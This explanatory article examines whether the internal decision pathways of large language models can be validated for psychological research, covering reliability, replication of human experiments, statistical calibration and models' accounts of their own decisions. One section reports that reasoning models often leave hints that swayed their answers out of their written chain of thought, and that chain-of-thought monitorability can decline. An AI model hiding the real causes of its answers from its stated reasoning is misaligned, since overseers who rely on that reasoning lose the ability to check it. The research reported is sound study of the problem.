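# Can the internal decision pathways of large language models be validated for scientific use?

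## Language models as research subjects, and what validating a decision pathway means

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such networks. Psychologists and other social scientists use these models to sort interview transcripts or draft survey questions, but they have also begun to study the models themselves. They give a model a personality questionnaire, a moral dilemma or a choice between gambles, then record its answers and analyse them much as they would a person's. In these studies the model is the research subject and its responses are the data.

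Some conclusions from this work concern only the models' answers. If a model turns down a risky bet, a careful record of its answer is enough evidence to report that it did so. But a researcher who reports that the model is averse to risk is making a claim about why it gave that answer, and so about its decision pathway. A decision pathway is the chain of internal states and operations that causes a model to give one answer rather than another. Validating a pathway means collecting evidence that a proposed description of this chain is correct at the level of detail the scientific claim requires.

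Anyone can download many language models and record every number they compute, which isn't possible with a human brain. But the numbers are unlabeled, and more than one account of them can fit the same answers.

### Tools and subjects

Zhicheng Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University in Seoul, sorts research with language models by what the researcher wants to learn about. Where the target lies outside the model, Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, speaks of tool use. One example is the work of the cognitive scientist Sean Trott, who had GPT-4 rate words for properties such as concreteness. Lin (2025), in *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, reports that these ratings correlated with human judgments as well as human annotators agree with one another on average, and sometimes better. Someone who needs a list of concrete words for a memory experiment can stop there.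 How GPT-4 arrived at a high score for "hammer" is beside the point. (The case does sit near a border. Once the ratings stand in for what a sample of people would have said, the researcher is simulating people.)

Lin separates three uses of a model as a research subject. One is behavioural characterisation, which describes how the model responds under stated conditions. Takemoto (2024) gave GPT models moral dilemmas and reported human-like preferences for saving more lives and for saving humans over animals. This is unobjectionable as a record of answers to those prompts, but the phrase "ethical preferences" is harder to defend, because Oh and Demberg (2025) found that many of the preferences reversed when they relabelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

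In human simulation, researchers use a model's responses to estimate how people would respond. Niszczota and colleagues (2025) told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to "play the role of an adult from" the United States or South Korea and measured the simulated people's Big Five personality traits. GPT-4 reproduced the known differences between the two countries, as Lin recounts in the simulation guide, while GPT-3.5 showed no meaningful pattern. The study was meant to simulate the personalities of Americans and South Koreans, not to measure GPT-4's own.

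Cognitive modelling treats a language model's internal processes as evidence about human mental processes. Caucheteux and King, among others, have compared activity inside language models with recordings of human brain activity during language tasks. Flórez Sánchez (2025) surveys this literature in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research* and describes the parallels they and others have drawn between particular layers of the networks and particular regions of the cortex. Trott's *Should psycholinguists use LLMs as "model organisms"?* illustrates what psychologists hope to learn from such work. Neurophysiologists study rats because they can record from single neurons and disable them, which would be unethical in people, but rats don't have language. A language model might fill the gap. A researcher could ask at what depth the network distinguishes the financial sense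 of "bank" from the riverside sense, and whether it does so before or after it distinguishes nouns from verbs.

### How the burden of evidence grows

Lin's central argument is that stronger claims need more evidence, and that the requirements accumulate. When a model is used as a tool, its output should be accurate against a known criterion, rewording the prompt should not change the results much, and any probabilities it gives should match how often it is right. Describing the model with a psychological label also requires reliable scores, evidence that they mean what the label implies, and a design that rules out results caused by accidents of wording or settings. To simulate people, the model must also reproduce the spread of human answers or the effects of human experiments, and the match has to survive changes of prompt format, task design and comparison population that don't alter what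 is being measured. For cognitive modelling, Lin asks for evidence, beyond similar answers, that the processes inside the model are informative about human cognition. An earlier article, *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* (Lin, 2024), calls inferring similar mechanisms from similar answers the "alignment as explanation" fallacy.

Lin illustrates the range of uses with a single output, "I am anxious". If a researcher uses that sentence as material for an experiment, only its wording matters. If it counts towards the model's score on an anxiety scale, the researcher has to say what in the model the score refers to. If it stands for what a patient would say, the researcher needs patients to compare it with. If it is used to learn how anxiety works, the process that produced it matters most.

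The steps may not always have to follow this order. Lin leaves open whether cognitive modelling could sometimes go ahead without full fidelity to human populations. Trott's "bank" question suggests that it could, because answering it requires a model that behaves like people on one task, not one that reproduces the opinions of a nation. Researchers also often need evidence about process before they reach cognitive modelling, because much behavioural characterisation already uses psychological labels that imply a process.

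Human simulation is the contested case. Flórez Sánchez describes a position called reliabilism, which holds that a simulation whose workings nobody can inspect is still justified if its past performance shows that it works. On this view, a close enough match with human data validates the simulation. Opponents reply that a flawed procedure can produce correct results, so validation also requires some account of how the model produces the match. Which side is right in a given study depends on how far the researcher intends to generalize beyond the conditions already checked.

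### Where the demand for process evidence comes from

Long before there were language models, psychologists worried about how people answer test questions, because people also reach right answers by unintended routes. The American reference work on such matters is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) have published it together since 1966, according to NCME's *Testing Standards* page. The 2014 edition treats validity as a property of a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use, not of the test itself.

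The *Standards* recognise five sources of evidence for an interpretation of test scores: the content of the test, the response processes of the people who take it, the internal structure of their answers, the relations of the scores to other variables, and the consequences of testing. Response-process evidence supports the claim that people reached their answers by the process the interpretation assumes. For example, if pupils can pass a test of mathematical reasoning by applying a memorised procedure that works only on those items, a high score does not show that they reasoned. To find out how pupils reached their answers, testers can question them about their strategies, keep successive drafts, time the responses or track eye movements.

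The *Standards* require this only where the case for an interpretation rests on premises about what goes on in the test taker's mind. A teacher who wants to know only whether pupils can solve an equation, for example, does not need to know which of several methods each pupil used. The same condition applies to language models, so whether a model's pathway needs validating depends on what is being claimed about the model. The methods used to study test takers transfer less well. Eye tracking is impossible, and asking a model to describe its strategy produces more text whose origin is equally uncertain.

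In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed a stricter definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. They therefore argued that validation research should study the processes by which the attribute affects the score, not how the attribute correlates with other attributes. A thermometer meets the condition because heat exists and expands the mercury. Correlating its readings with ice cream sales would not show how heat produces those readings.

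It is unclear whether language models meet this condition. Anxiety in people requires an experience of time, a lasting self and a body that threats can harm, and Lin points out that nobody has established these in current models. A model may still endorse the statement "I worry about the future", and its answers across a whole questionnaire may be statistically acceptable, but if the attribute does not exist in the model, no statistic can make the scores a measure of it.

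Freiesleben (2026) prefers a less demanding standard, a nomological account, on which a construct such as anxiety gets its meaning from its place in a network of lawful relations with other things. Researchers can then work with a construct without first settling whether the attribute exists inside the model. This standard seems more practical for many behavioural studies, but it helps less with claims about the decision pathway, because those claims are themselves causal.

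### The right answer from the wrong process

Lin calls the central danger mechanistic substitution, where the computation that generates an output differs from the psychological process assumed when interpreting the score. The classic example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its handler's involuntary movements.

Tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe, provide a cleaner example. Strachan and colleagues (2024) gave several models a series of these tests. Meta's LLaMA2-70B did poorly on most of them but beat both GPT-4 and the human participants on the faux pas test, one of the hardest. In this test, a character makes a hurtful remark without knowing some crucial fact, and the test-taker must say whether the speaker knew it. In the standard stories, the speaker never does. LLaMA2-70B was strongly inclined to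 say that characters are ignorant, whatever the story, which was enough for a top score on this test. When the researchers added stories implying that the speaker did know, the model failed to adjust.

A test can also understate a model's ability. On the same test, GPT-4 scored low because it was cautious about committing to an answer when asked directly whether the speaker knew. When asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or did not know, it answered correctly. A researcher who took the low score at face value would have wrongly reported that GPT-4 lacked the ability.

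The charge of substitution also needs evidence, and Lin's account of it is too quick. Lin contrasts psychological processes with "next-token prediction", but that phrase describes the task on which developers train the network and the form of its output, not the processes inside it. Predicting the next word of a detective story, for example, may require working out who committed the crime. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition*, note that researchers who trace computations inside models have reported planning and reasoning in several steps, and also justifications constructed after the fact. Researchers therefore have to check case by case whether a model substitutes a shortcut for the process of interest.

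### A choice between a safe amount and a lottery

Suppose a researcher offers a model a choice between 50 tokens of play money for certain and a lottery with a 50% chance of *n* tokens and otherwise nothing. At *n* = 100 the two options have the same expected value, so a model that simply calculated expected values would switch to the lottery there. Suppose this model takes the safe amount until *n* reaches 125 and the lottery from then on. Its choices seem to include a premium for risk, and the researcher might well describe it as risk-averse.

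One procedure that would produce this is a curved utility. The model assigns an amount *x* the value *x*^*a*, with *a* below 1, so that each further token adds less value than the one before. It switches where the safe amount and the lottery have equal value:

50^*a* = 0.5 × 125^*a*, so 2.5^*a* = 2, and *a* = ln 2 / ln 2.5 ≈ 0.76.

Another is a fixed cut-off, which takes the lottery if the prize is at least 125, whatever the safe amount. Both procedures are invented examples, not findings about any real model. When the safe amount is 50, they give the same answer for every *n*. When the safe amount changes, their answers differ for some *n*, because the curved utility always switches at two and a half times the safe amount while the cut-off stays at 125.

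| Safe amount | Equal expected value at *n* = | Curved utility switches at *n* = | Fixed cut-off switches at *n* = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 50 | 125 |
| 50 | 100 | 125 | 125 |
| 100 | 200 | 250 | 125 |

The cut-off model chooses a lottery worth 62.5 tokens on average over a certain 100, but it chooses a certain 20 over a lottery worth 60. The first choice looks risk-seeking and the second risk-averse, but the model has no attitude to risk, so its switch point cannot measure risk aversion under the condition that Borsboom and colleagues set. The curved-utility model has at least a candidate for that attribute, the exponent *a*, and changing it would move the switch point. With a safe amount of 50, an exponent of 0.5 puts the switch at 200. Whether the exponent should be given the name of a human trait is a separate question.

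The example also shows that a simulation's past accuracy may not carry over to new questions. If people also switched at 125 when the safe amount is 50, a simulation could match them perfectly on that question and still be wrong by a factor of two on the next.

Here, one extra question can distinguish the two procedures without examining the network's internals. But the researcher had to think of the cut-off rule to ask that question. And a switch at 250 would rule out the cut-off rule without showing that anything in the network computes a utility.

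### From prompt to answer

Current language models are almost all transformers, a type of network that Lin explains for psychologists in the 2024 article. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, small units of text that may be words, parts of words or single characters. The network then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers.

The vectors pass through a stack of layers, sometimes dozens, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it computes how strongly the token relates to the others it can draw on and mixes in information from them accordingly. This is how the vector for "bank" comes to depend on whether the word "river" appeared earlier in the sentence. The feed-forward part then works on each vector separately, responding to patterns in it and adding the result to the vector. After the last layer, the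 network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule picks one (at a temperature setting of zero, the most probable), the software appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

Suppose the lottery prompt ends by asking for a single letter, A for the safe amount or B for the lottery. The decision is whichever letter gets the higher probability, and the switch point is the value of *n* at which B overtakes A. Those probabilities are computed from only the vector at the final position, so the 50, the 50% and the *n* can influence the answer only if attention carries their influence to that position in one or more layers. If the model writes out some working before it answers, each token it writes becomes input for later ones, so the pathway is longer and runs partly through the text.

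Activations are the numbers that the network computes at a given layer and position. They vary with the prompt, unlike the network's weights, which stay fixed after training. A fairly small network with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers produces nearly eight million activations for a 60-token prompt, even counting only the vectors that leave each layer.

Researchers can read a network's activations by recording them and testing whether they carry some piece of information, such as the size of the safe amount. They can also change activations in the middle of a run, by deleting some, adding to them or replacing them with activations from a different prompt, and then see whether the answer changes. Reading alone doesn't show whether the network uses the information. A cut-off model's activations might well carry the information that the safe amount is 50 even though the model doesn't use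 it to produce its answer.

Both require access to the inside of the network, which limits the models researchers can study. Open-weight models allow this access because anyone can download their parameters. Companies mostly offer the most capable models only through an interface that takes in and returns text, and Li and colleagues expect this to push research towards behaviour. With such a model, an outside researcher can still change the safe amount in the prompt from 50 to 100 and see where the switch moves. With an open-weight model, the researcher can also leave the prompt at 50, alter the activations that carry the safe amount, and check whether the switch still moves.

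## What can be validated from outputs alone

A researcher who can only prompt a model and read its answers can still check whether those answers are steady enough to interpret. Psychologists call this reliability and distinguish three kinds, which Lin applies to language models. Retest reliability means that the same question gets much the same answer on another occasion. Parallel-forms reliability means that differently worded questions with the same meaning get the same answer. Internal consistency means that the answers to several questions about one trait agree with each other. In the lottery example, the model should still switch at 125 next week, and when the lottery is option A instead of option B. It should also show similar caution in other questions about risk.

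Reliability matters because it limits how well a score can agree with anything else. Write a score as X = T + E, where T is the part that would recur every time and E is random error. The reliability is the share of the variance in X that comes from T. Since random error is unrelated to any outside criterion C,

corr(X, C) = √reliability × corr(T, C).

A measure with a reliability of 0.40 cannot correlate above √0.40 ≈ 0.63 with any criterion, even one measured perfectly. With a perfectly measured criterion, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.32. Lin gives 0.70 to 0.90 as the usual benchmark for human instruments and reports that many measurements of language models fall well below it. A reliability coefficient describes differences among test takers, so computing one requires scores from many models or many simulated people. For a single model, reporting how much its answers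 change when the question is repeated or reworded is more informative.

High reliability can also be easy to achieve. At a temperature of zero, retest reliability is nearly perfect, though this may be the setting least like ordinary use. Internal consistency can arise because a model answers a whole questionnaire in one session. Its earlier answers become part of the prompt for later ones, so it may only be continuing the text coherently. Researchers can avoid this by keeping each answer out of later prompts. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that turns published human studies into programs for language models and includes this option.

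High reliability does not rule out an error that is the same every time. For example, a model that always scores as risk-averse may be reproducing the most common attitude in its training text.

### Labels, punctuation and order

Language models have done worst on parallel forms, which present the same question in different ways. Oh and Demberg altered models' judgments of the moral dilemmas by relabelling the dilemmas, and also by turning the instruction "Respond with one word only." into a polite question. Lin reports that changes to labels, order and other details could make models change their answers more than 70% of the time. Gupta and colleagues (2024) got different trait profiles from personality questionnaires when they switched between lettered and numbered options or reversed the scale. On tasks with right and wrong answers, Sclar and colleagues (2024) and others found that spacing,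 punctuation and the order of worked examples could move accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. These figures are the upper ends of ranges and come from models that developers have since replaced.

Such results are evidence about the decision pathway, even without a look inside the network. If changing the labels reverses a choice about whom to save, the choice did not depend on the moral content alone. Outputs can therefore refute a description of a pathway, but getting the same choice under every rewording would not confirm one.

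Some models answer much more consistently than others. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) had eight models play the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. They wrote ten neutral wordings by hand and ran each ten times, for up to 100 answers per condition. They varied the amount, the unit and the system prompt, which is the standing instruction a developer places before the user's message. DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an even split. Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers varied greatly with the wording, and it gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than "Bitcoin". Long system prompts copied from commercial products made several models more generous. Some of the variation may come from the scoring, since each model extracted the numbers from its own free-text answers.

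A model can play this game consistently without playing it like a person. Humans give away about 28% on average and tend to give a smaller share as the sum grows, so a model that splits every amount evenly is a poor simulation of a human player.

More recently, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, asked GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a smaller Qwen model to score people's psychological traits from written records, on a scale from −1 to 1. Depending on the model, scores moved by an average of 0.04 to 0.09 when the researchers replaced irrelevant background statements, and by 0.04 to 0.11 when they reversed the order of the statements. These shifts are modest, at most about 6% of the scale. But the researchers used the models as tools to rate other people's texts and did not test relabelled options, so we still don't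 know whether current models reverse their own moral choices when the labels change.

### A thousand answers from one model

Researchers often run one prompt 1,000 times and analyse the answers as if they came from 1,000 participants. Lin lists this among the threats to statistical conclusions, because it makes confidence intervals far too narrow. With the lottery prompt, drawing 1,000 letters at a temperature of 1 only estimates the probabilities of A and B, which a researcher with access to the network could read off. The extra draws add no information about how the answer varies across wordings or people.

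Suppose the model picks the lottery 70% of the time on average across all reasonable wordings, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between wordings. A researcher who runs one wording 1,000 times gets an estimate of that average with a true standard error of about 20 points. The usual formula, which treats the runs as independent participants, gives about 1.4 points. Splitting the 1,000 runs evenly across ten wordings reduces the true standard error to about 6.5 points.

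Running a model many more times can add little information. In an early study, *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) ran GPT-3.5 about 1,000 times on each of 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a large project that had repeated psychology experiments with human participants. In six of the studies, the model gave nearly the same answer every time to a central question, which made the planned analysis impossible. When asked about political orientation, the model chose the most conservative option in 1,026 of 1,030 runs and never chose a liberal one. The researchers call this the "correct answer" effect, because the model responded to matters of opinion as though they had a correct answer. Later models still show it. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) lists effects that could not be computed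 for the same reason, and all three frontier models that Ye and colleagues tested gave completely uniform answers in one pair of experimental conditions.

Giving the model 1,000 different personal profiles produces more variety, but the same network simulates every person, so its errors about people in general may appear in all 1,000.

### Repeating human experiments on models

How much the mismatch with people matters depends on the claim. Liu and colleagues point out that when a study is about AI behaviour, a departure from human results is as informative as a match. When a model is used to simulate people, the researcher has to show that its results match theirs, usually by repeating published experiments with the model in place of the participants.

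In the best-known study of this kind, *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?* (2024), Cui, Li and Zhou repeated 154 psychological experiments with GPT-4. They separated main effects, such as a warning label reducing sales, from interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another, as when the label works only on older buyers. GPT-4 reproduced the direction and statistical significance of 76% of 618 main effects and 47% of 138 interactions. A 2025 version of the study covers 156 experiments and adds Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Its reproduction rates were 73% to 81% for main effects and 46% to 63% for interactions, according to *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026). *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) tested 133 published findings about the effects of media and found a wider gap. Its simulated participants reproduced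 84 of 111 main effects (76%) but only 27% of the interactions. Interactions are also harder to replicate with people, partly because they need larger samples.

These rates overstate the models' accuracy because they leave out the experiments in which people showed no effect. In the 2025 version, GPT-4 produced a significant main effect in 68% of such cases, Claude in 80% and DeepSeek in 83%. Across all main effects, 80.6% of GPT-4's results were significant, compared with 73.4% of the human ones. Together, these figures imply that GPT-4 gave a significant result in about 85% of the cases where people did. So if a new hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true of people, a significant result from GPT-4 raises that chance only to about 56% (0.85 divided by 0.85 + 0.68). The true figure may be a little higher, since some of the human studies may have had samples too small to detect a real effect.

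The models also got the sizes of effects wrong. A standardised effect size is the difference between two groups divided by the spread within them. GPT-4 exaggerated the differences by 147% on average, and the spread of its responses was 45% smaller than people's. Both errors inflate the effect size. In the first version of the study, fewer than one in five of GPT-4's confidence intervals contained the original effect size. The most extreme case, from Park and colleagues, involves people's tendency to judge an expensive item from a cheap category as a more generous gift than a pricier item from an expensive category. Many Labs 2 measured this effect at 0.78 standard deviations, and GPT-3.5 produced 9.25.

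Accuracy also varied by topic. GPT-4 reproduced 42% of main effects in studies that involved race, compared with 77% in other studies. Claude showed no significant gap, so a weakness in one model does not necessarily appear in another.

Ye and colleagues used the same protocol in 2026 on 15 studies. Their three frontier models and the smaller Qwen model got the direction of the effect right in 79% to 83% of cases. But across 25 effects, the frontier models missed the human effect size by 1.25 to 3.9 standard deviations on average, while Qwen missed by 0.8. Where people had shown no significant effect, the four models correctly returned none in only two to five comparisons. Chiron, which Ye and colleagues trained for this purpose, did so in 14. The test is small, and Ye and colleagues have an interest in the other models doing badly. Still, the errors are in the same direction as those Cui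 and colleagues found, so more capable general-purpose models seem unlikely to have fixed the problem. Ye and colleagues blame the training that makes chat models agreeable and uniform. This is consistent with the reduced spread, but they did not isolate the training's effect.

### Why a good record is not enough

In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) call the common use of such results heuristic validation. Researchers show that a model matches people in some experiments, then use it instead of people in related ones. This applies the reliabilist argument. Hullman and colleagues consider heuristic validation useful for exploration, such as choosing which designs to try on people, but not for confirming a hypothesis.

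Ludwig and colleagues (2025) set out conditions under which simulated answers could replace human ones. One is that the model's training data contain no scenarios from the population the researcher wants to generalise to. Otherwise the model may do well on published experiments because it has memorised them, and do worse on new ones. Cui and colleagues looked for signs of this and found no significant difference between older and newer studies (75% against 68% for GPT-4). This is weak reassurance, because the figure was still higher for older studies, as we would expect if the model had memorised them. Companies rarely publish the training data of their most capable models, so outsiders usually can't tell whether the condition is met.

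The other condition is harder to meet. Replacing real answers with simulated ones must not change the averages that the analysis uses to compute its result. A model that is right on average can still fail this condition if its errors differ between the groups being compared. For example, suppose supporters of one party give $20 to a charity on average and supporters of the other give $24. If a model guesses $19 and $25, its errors cancel out overall when the groups are the same size, but it estimates the difference between the parties at $6 instead of $4, which is 50% too high. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues (2024) in which predicted labels were 90% accurate, but a regression that used them was biased by roughly 30%. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

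A track record can give a rigorous estimate of a model's accuracy within a defined population of tasks. Manning and Horton (2025) defined a finite population of games by systematically varying the rules, then compared the model with people on a random sample of them. Because the sample was random, the model's accuracy on it is a fair estimate of its accuracy on the whole population, even if the model has memorised some of the games. This answers the reliabilist's critics on how far the record extends, but only within the population the researcher defined.

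### Correcting simulated answers with human ones

Statistical calibration, the approach that Hullman and colleagues prefer for confirmatory work, does not require the model to be accurate. The researcher collects human answers from a subsample, measures how wrong the model is about those people, and corrects the simulated result by that amount. For an average, the estimator is

calibrated mean = simulated mean + average of (human answer − model answer) in the subsample.

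Suppose a researcher wants to know the average switch point in some population when the safe amount is 50. A model simulates 10,000 people from short descriptions, and their average switch point is 125. The researcher also asks 100 real people, drawn at random from the same population, and has the model simulate each of them. The real people switch at 138 on average, and their simulated versions at 123. The model's average for these 100 people is 15 too low, so the researcher adds 15 to 125 to get a calibrated estimate of 140.

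If the model's answers are too low on average, the correction adds the shortfall back to the simulated mean, give or take sampling error. This works whatever the size of the model's error. It requires that the simulated and real people come from the same population, that nobody trained the model on the answers in the subsample, and that the subsample is large enough to estimate the error well.

The calibrated estimate is worth computing only if it is more precise than the average of the real people's answers alone. With many simulated people, nearly all its uncertainty comes from the correction, whose variance is the variance of (human answer − model answer) divided by the number of real people, *n*. If human and simulated answers have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the correction's variance is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/*n*. Using only the real people's answers gives a variance of σ²/*n*.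 The calibrated estimate is therefore more precise only if ρ exceeds one half.

Hullman and colleagues also describe a tuned version, prediction-powered inference, which starts from the human average and adds an adjustment based on the model's answers. The adjustment is multiplied by a factor λ, chosen to minimize the variance; setting λ to 1 gives the simple estimator. The table continues the example, assuming a standard deviation of 40 for both human and model answers. The answers from the 100 real people alone would give a standard error of 4.00.

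| Correlation between human and simulated answers | Standard error, untuned | Standard error, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.67 | 4.00 |
| 0.2 | 5.08 | 3.92 |
| 0.5 | 4.02 | 3.47 |
| 0.8 | 2.56 | 2.42 |

At a correlation of 0.2, the untuned version gives a less precise estimate than the human data alone. The correlation needed to break even is lower if the model's answers vary less than people's, as they often do. If the standard deviation of the model's answers is half that of the human answers, a correlation of 0.25 is enough.

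The correlation in the table compares each person's answer with the model's answer for that person. It is easily confused with the correlations in replication studies, which compare average effects across experiments. Hewitt and colleagues (2024), for example, found a correlation of about 0.85 across 70 survey experiments. A model can rank experiments accurately by effect size and still predict individuals' answers poorly.

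So far the gains have been small. Broska and colleagues (2025) added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, and the result was at best as precise as 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. For a simple average, that gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between simulated and human decisions. At that correlation, if the two had equal variances, the untuned estimator would have done worse than the human data alone. Krsteski and colleagues (2025) gained up to 14% on two large surveys. The gains are limited partly because people often answer the same question differently on different days, and no model can predict that variation.

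The calibration argument does not depend on how the model produces its answers. Replacing the model with a random number generator would still give a valid estimate, only a less precise one. Researchers can therefore use calibration to estimate what a population does without knowing the model's decision pathway, but a successful estimate is not evidence about that pathway. If one model simulated people with the curved utility and another with the fixed cut-off, their calibrated estimates at a safe amount of 50 could be identical and equally valid.

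When the safe amount is 100, the old correction of 15 may be wrong for both models. Asking another 100 people the new question fixes either model's estimate, but their answers are evidence only about where people switch, and a larger sample would only locate that point more precisely.

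## What a model's own account of its decisions is worth

Instead of offering more lotteries, a researcher could ask the model why it took the safe 50 tokens. Either the curved-utility model or the fixed cut-off model might reply, "Because I dislike risk," since both learned to write from human text and people often give this reason for turning down a gamble.

Researchers collect three kinds of account from models. The first is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. The second is an explanation that a model gives after it has answered. The third is a model's response to a direct question about its internal state, such as how much weight it gives to price when choosing a flat.

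A chain of thought is part of the decision pathway. It is faithful if the answer depends on the written steps and the steps include whatever influenced the answer. An explanation given after the answer cannot have caused it, so the explanation is faithful only if it identifies what caused the answer.

Lindsey (2026) asks that a model's direct reports about its internal states be both accurate and grounded (*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*). A report is grounded if it depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. A model that says it is a transformer is correct, but it may have learned to say so in training without inspecting anything. Its explanation of a decision, given afterwards, can likewise be accurate without depending on how it made the decision.

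### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers usually test a chain of thought by adding a hint that points to one option in a multiple-choice question and seeing whether the model changes its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) follows the common practice of counting only the questions on which the model switches to the hinted option and having a second language model judge whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

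Chen and colleagues (2025) ran such tests on reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports that these models rarely mentioned the hints that had influenced them. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a more favourable study, which used only one type of hint and found QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 substantially more faithful than models without this training. The two results are compatible, since a reasoning model can mention hints more often than other models do and still omit most of them.

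Some of the missing information is available inside the network. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a property from activations, to predict whether a model would use a hint. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* also describes this work. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes did as well as a language model that read the whole chain of thought. Once the reasoning was complete, the probes did better than that language model.

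A chain of thought that leaves out a hint can still be accurate in the rest of its reasoning, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that it can also be faithful. For example, a model might work through the evidence correctly and omit only that an expert's opinion decided its answer. That text could support a claim that the model considered the evidence, but not that the evidence determined the answer.

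*Lie to Me* distinguishes a chain of thought's faithfulness from its monitorability, which is lower when the chain omits key factors, even if it appears faithful. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model's chain of thought had become less monitorable.

Researchers can also test the written steps by changing them. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them and inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed. In the lottery example, a researcher could let the model write that the gamble is worth 62.5 tokens on average, change the figure to 30 and have the model continue. If it still chooses the lottery, that calculation probably didn't determine its choice. This test requires that researchers can read and edit the reasoning.

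### Preferences planted in advance

Hint tests measure whether a model mentions one cause without being asked. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could give numerical reports of several causes when asked.

They made up 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth always chose between condos, for instance, and Thor between refrigerators. Each pair of options differed on the same five attributes, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100. The character preferred whichever option had the higher score:

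score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + *w*₃*a*₃ + *w*₄*a*₄ + *w*₅*a*₅,

where *w* is the weight on an attribute and *a* is the option's value on it, put on a common scale. A Macbeth with a weight of −80 on ceiling height strongly prefers low ceilings. Because the weights were random, common sense was no help in guessing them.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, or trained the finished models further, on 50 choices by each character. The 5,000 examples included each character's choices but not the weights behind them. To find out what the models had learned, the researchers had them make 50 new choices per character and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. These estimates correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

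Finally, they showed the models more pairs of options and asked only for the weights. Each request came in a separate conversation, so a model could not infer the weights from its earlier choices. The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the fine-tuning, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, which rules out general knowledge of what people like as the main explanation.

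A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variance in the learned weights (0.54²). Some of the remaining variance may be measurement error, because the learned weights are estimates from 50 choices each.

Plunkett and colleagues made the models' reports more accurate by training the models on the correct weights for half of the characters. When tested on the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the highest figure the researchers know of for people, about 0.80. The correlations also rose for 100 new characters for whom the researchers had planted no weights, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

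So the training taught the models more than a list of planted numbers. But the result for new characters is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the models could again report accurately by using common sense. A model that assumes Jean Valjean wants cheap cereal will choose the cheap cereal and report caring about price. The researchers did not test any other type of decision.

They also don't show how the models produced accurate reports. Training on Macbeth's choices might have given a model two separate dispositions, one to choose low ceilings and another to say that Macbeth likes them. The reports would then be accurate but not grounded.

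Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, examined this possibility in Qwen3, a family of open-weight models. They used the same kind of planted preferences and followed the 32-billion-parameter version through training. At an early checkpoint, its choices correlated with the planted weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its own choices at only about 0.25. By a later checkpoint these figures had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. A model can therefore reliably apply a preference well before it can describe it. Two smaller versions, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, learned to choose well, but their reports correlated negatively with their choices. Atkinson and colleagues cannot explain this result.

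How accurately the model reports a preference seems to depend on where the network stores it. The 14-billion-parameter version's reports were poor when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers, and markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the parts of the network that put things into words can use a preference only if an early enough layer stores it.

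To look for grounding, the researchers built 32 pairs of models. Both models in each pair chose well, but only one reported accurately. The researchers estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to the choices and to the reports, and compared the two patterns. On a measure where 1 means identical, similarity averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others. They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the behaviour.

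This is good evidence that accurate reports and choices tend to share a cause in these models. It doesn't establish this for any single model, because the similarity scores of the two groups overlap. A model that reports accurately but has a low score could be what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer without drawing on the process behind its choices.

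### Injecting a concept and asking for it back

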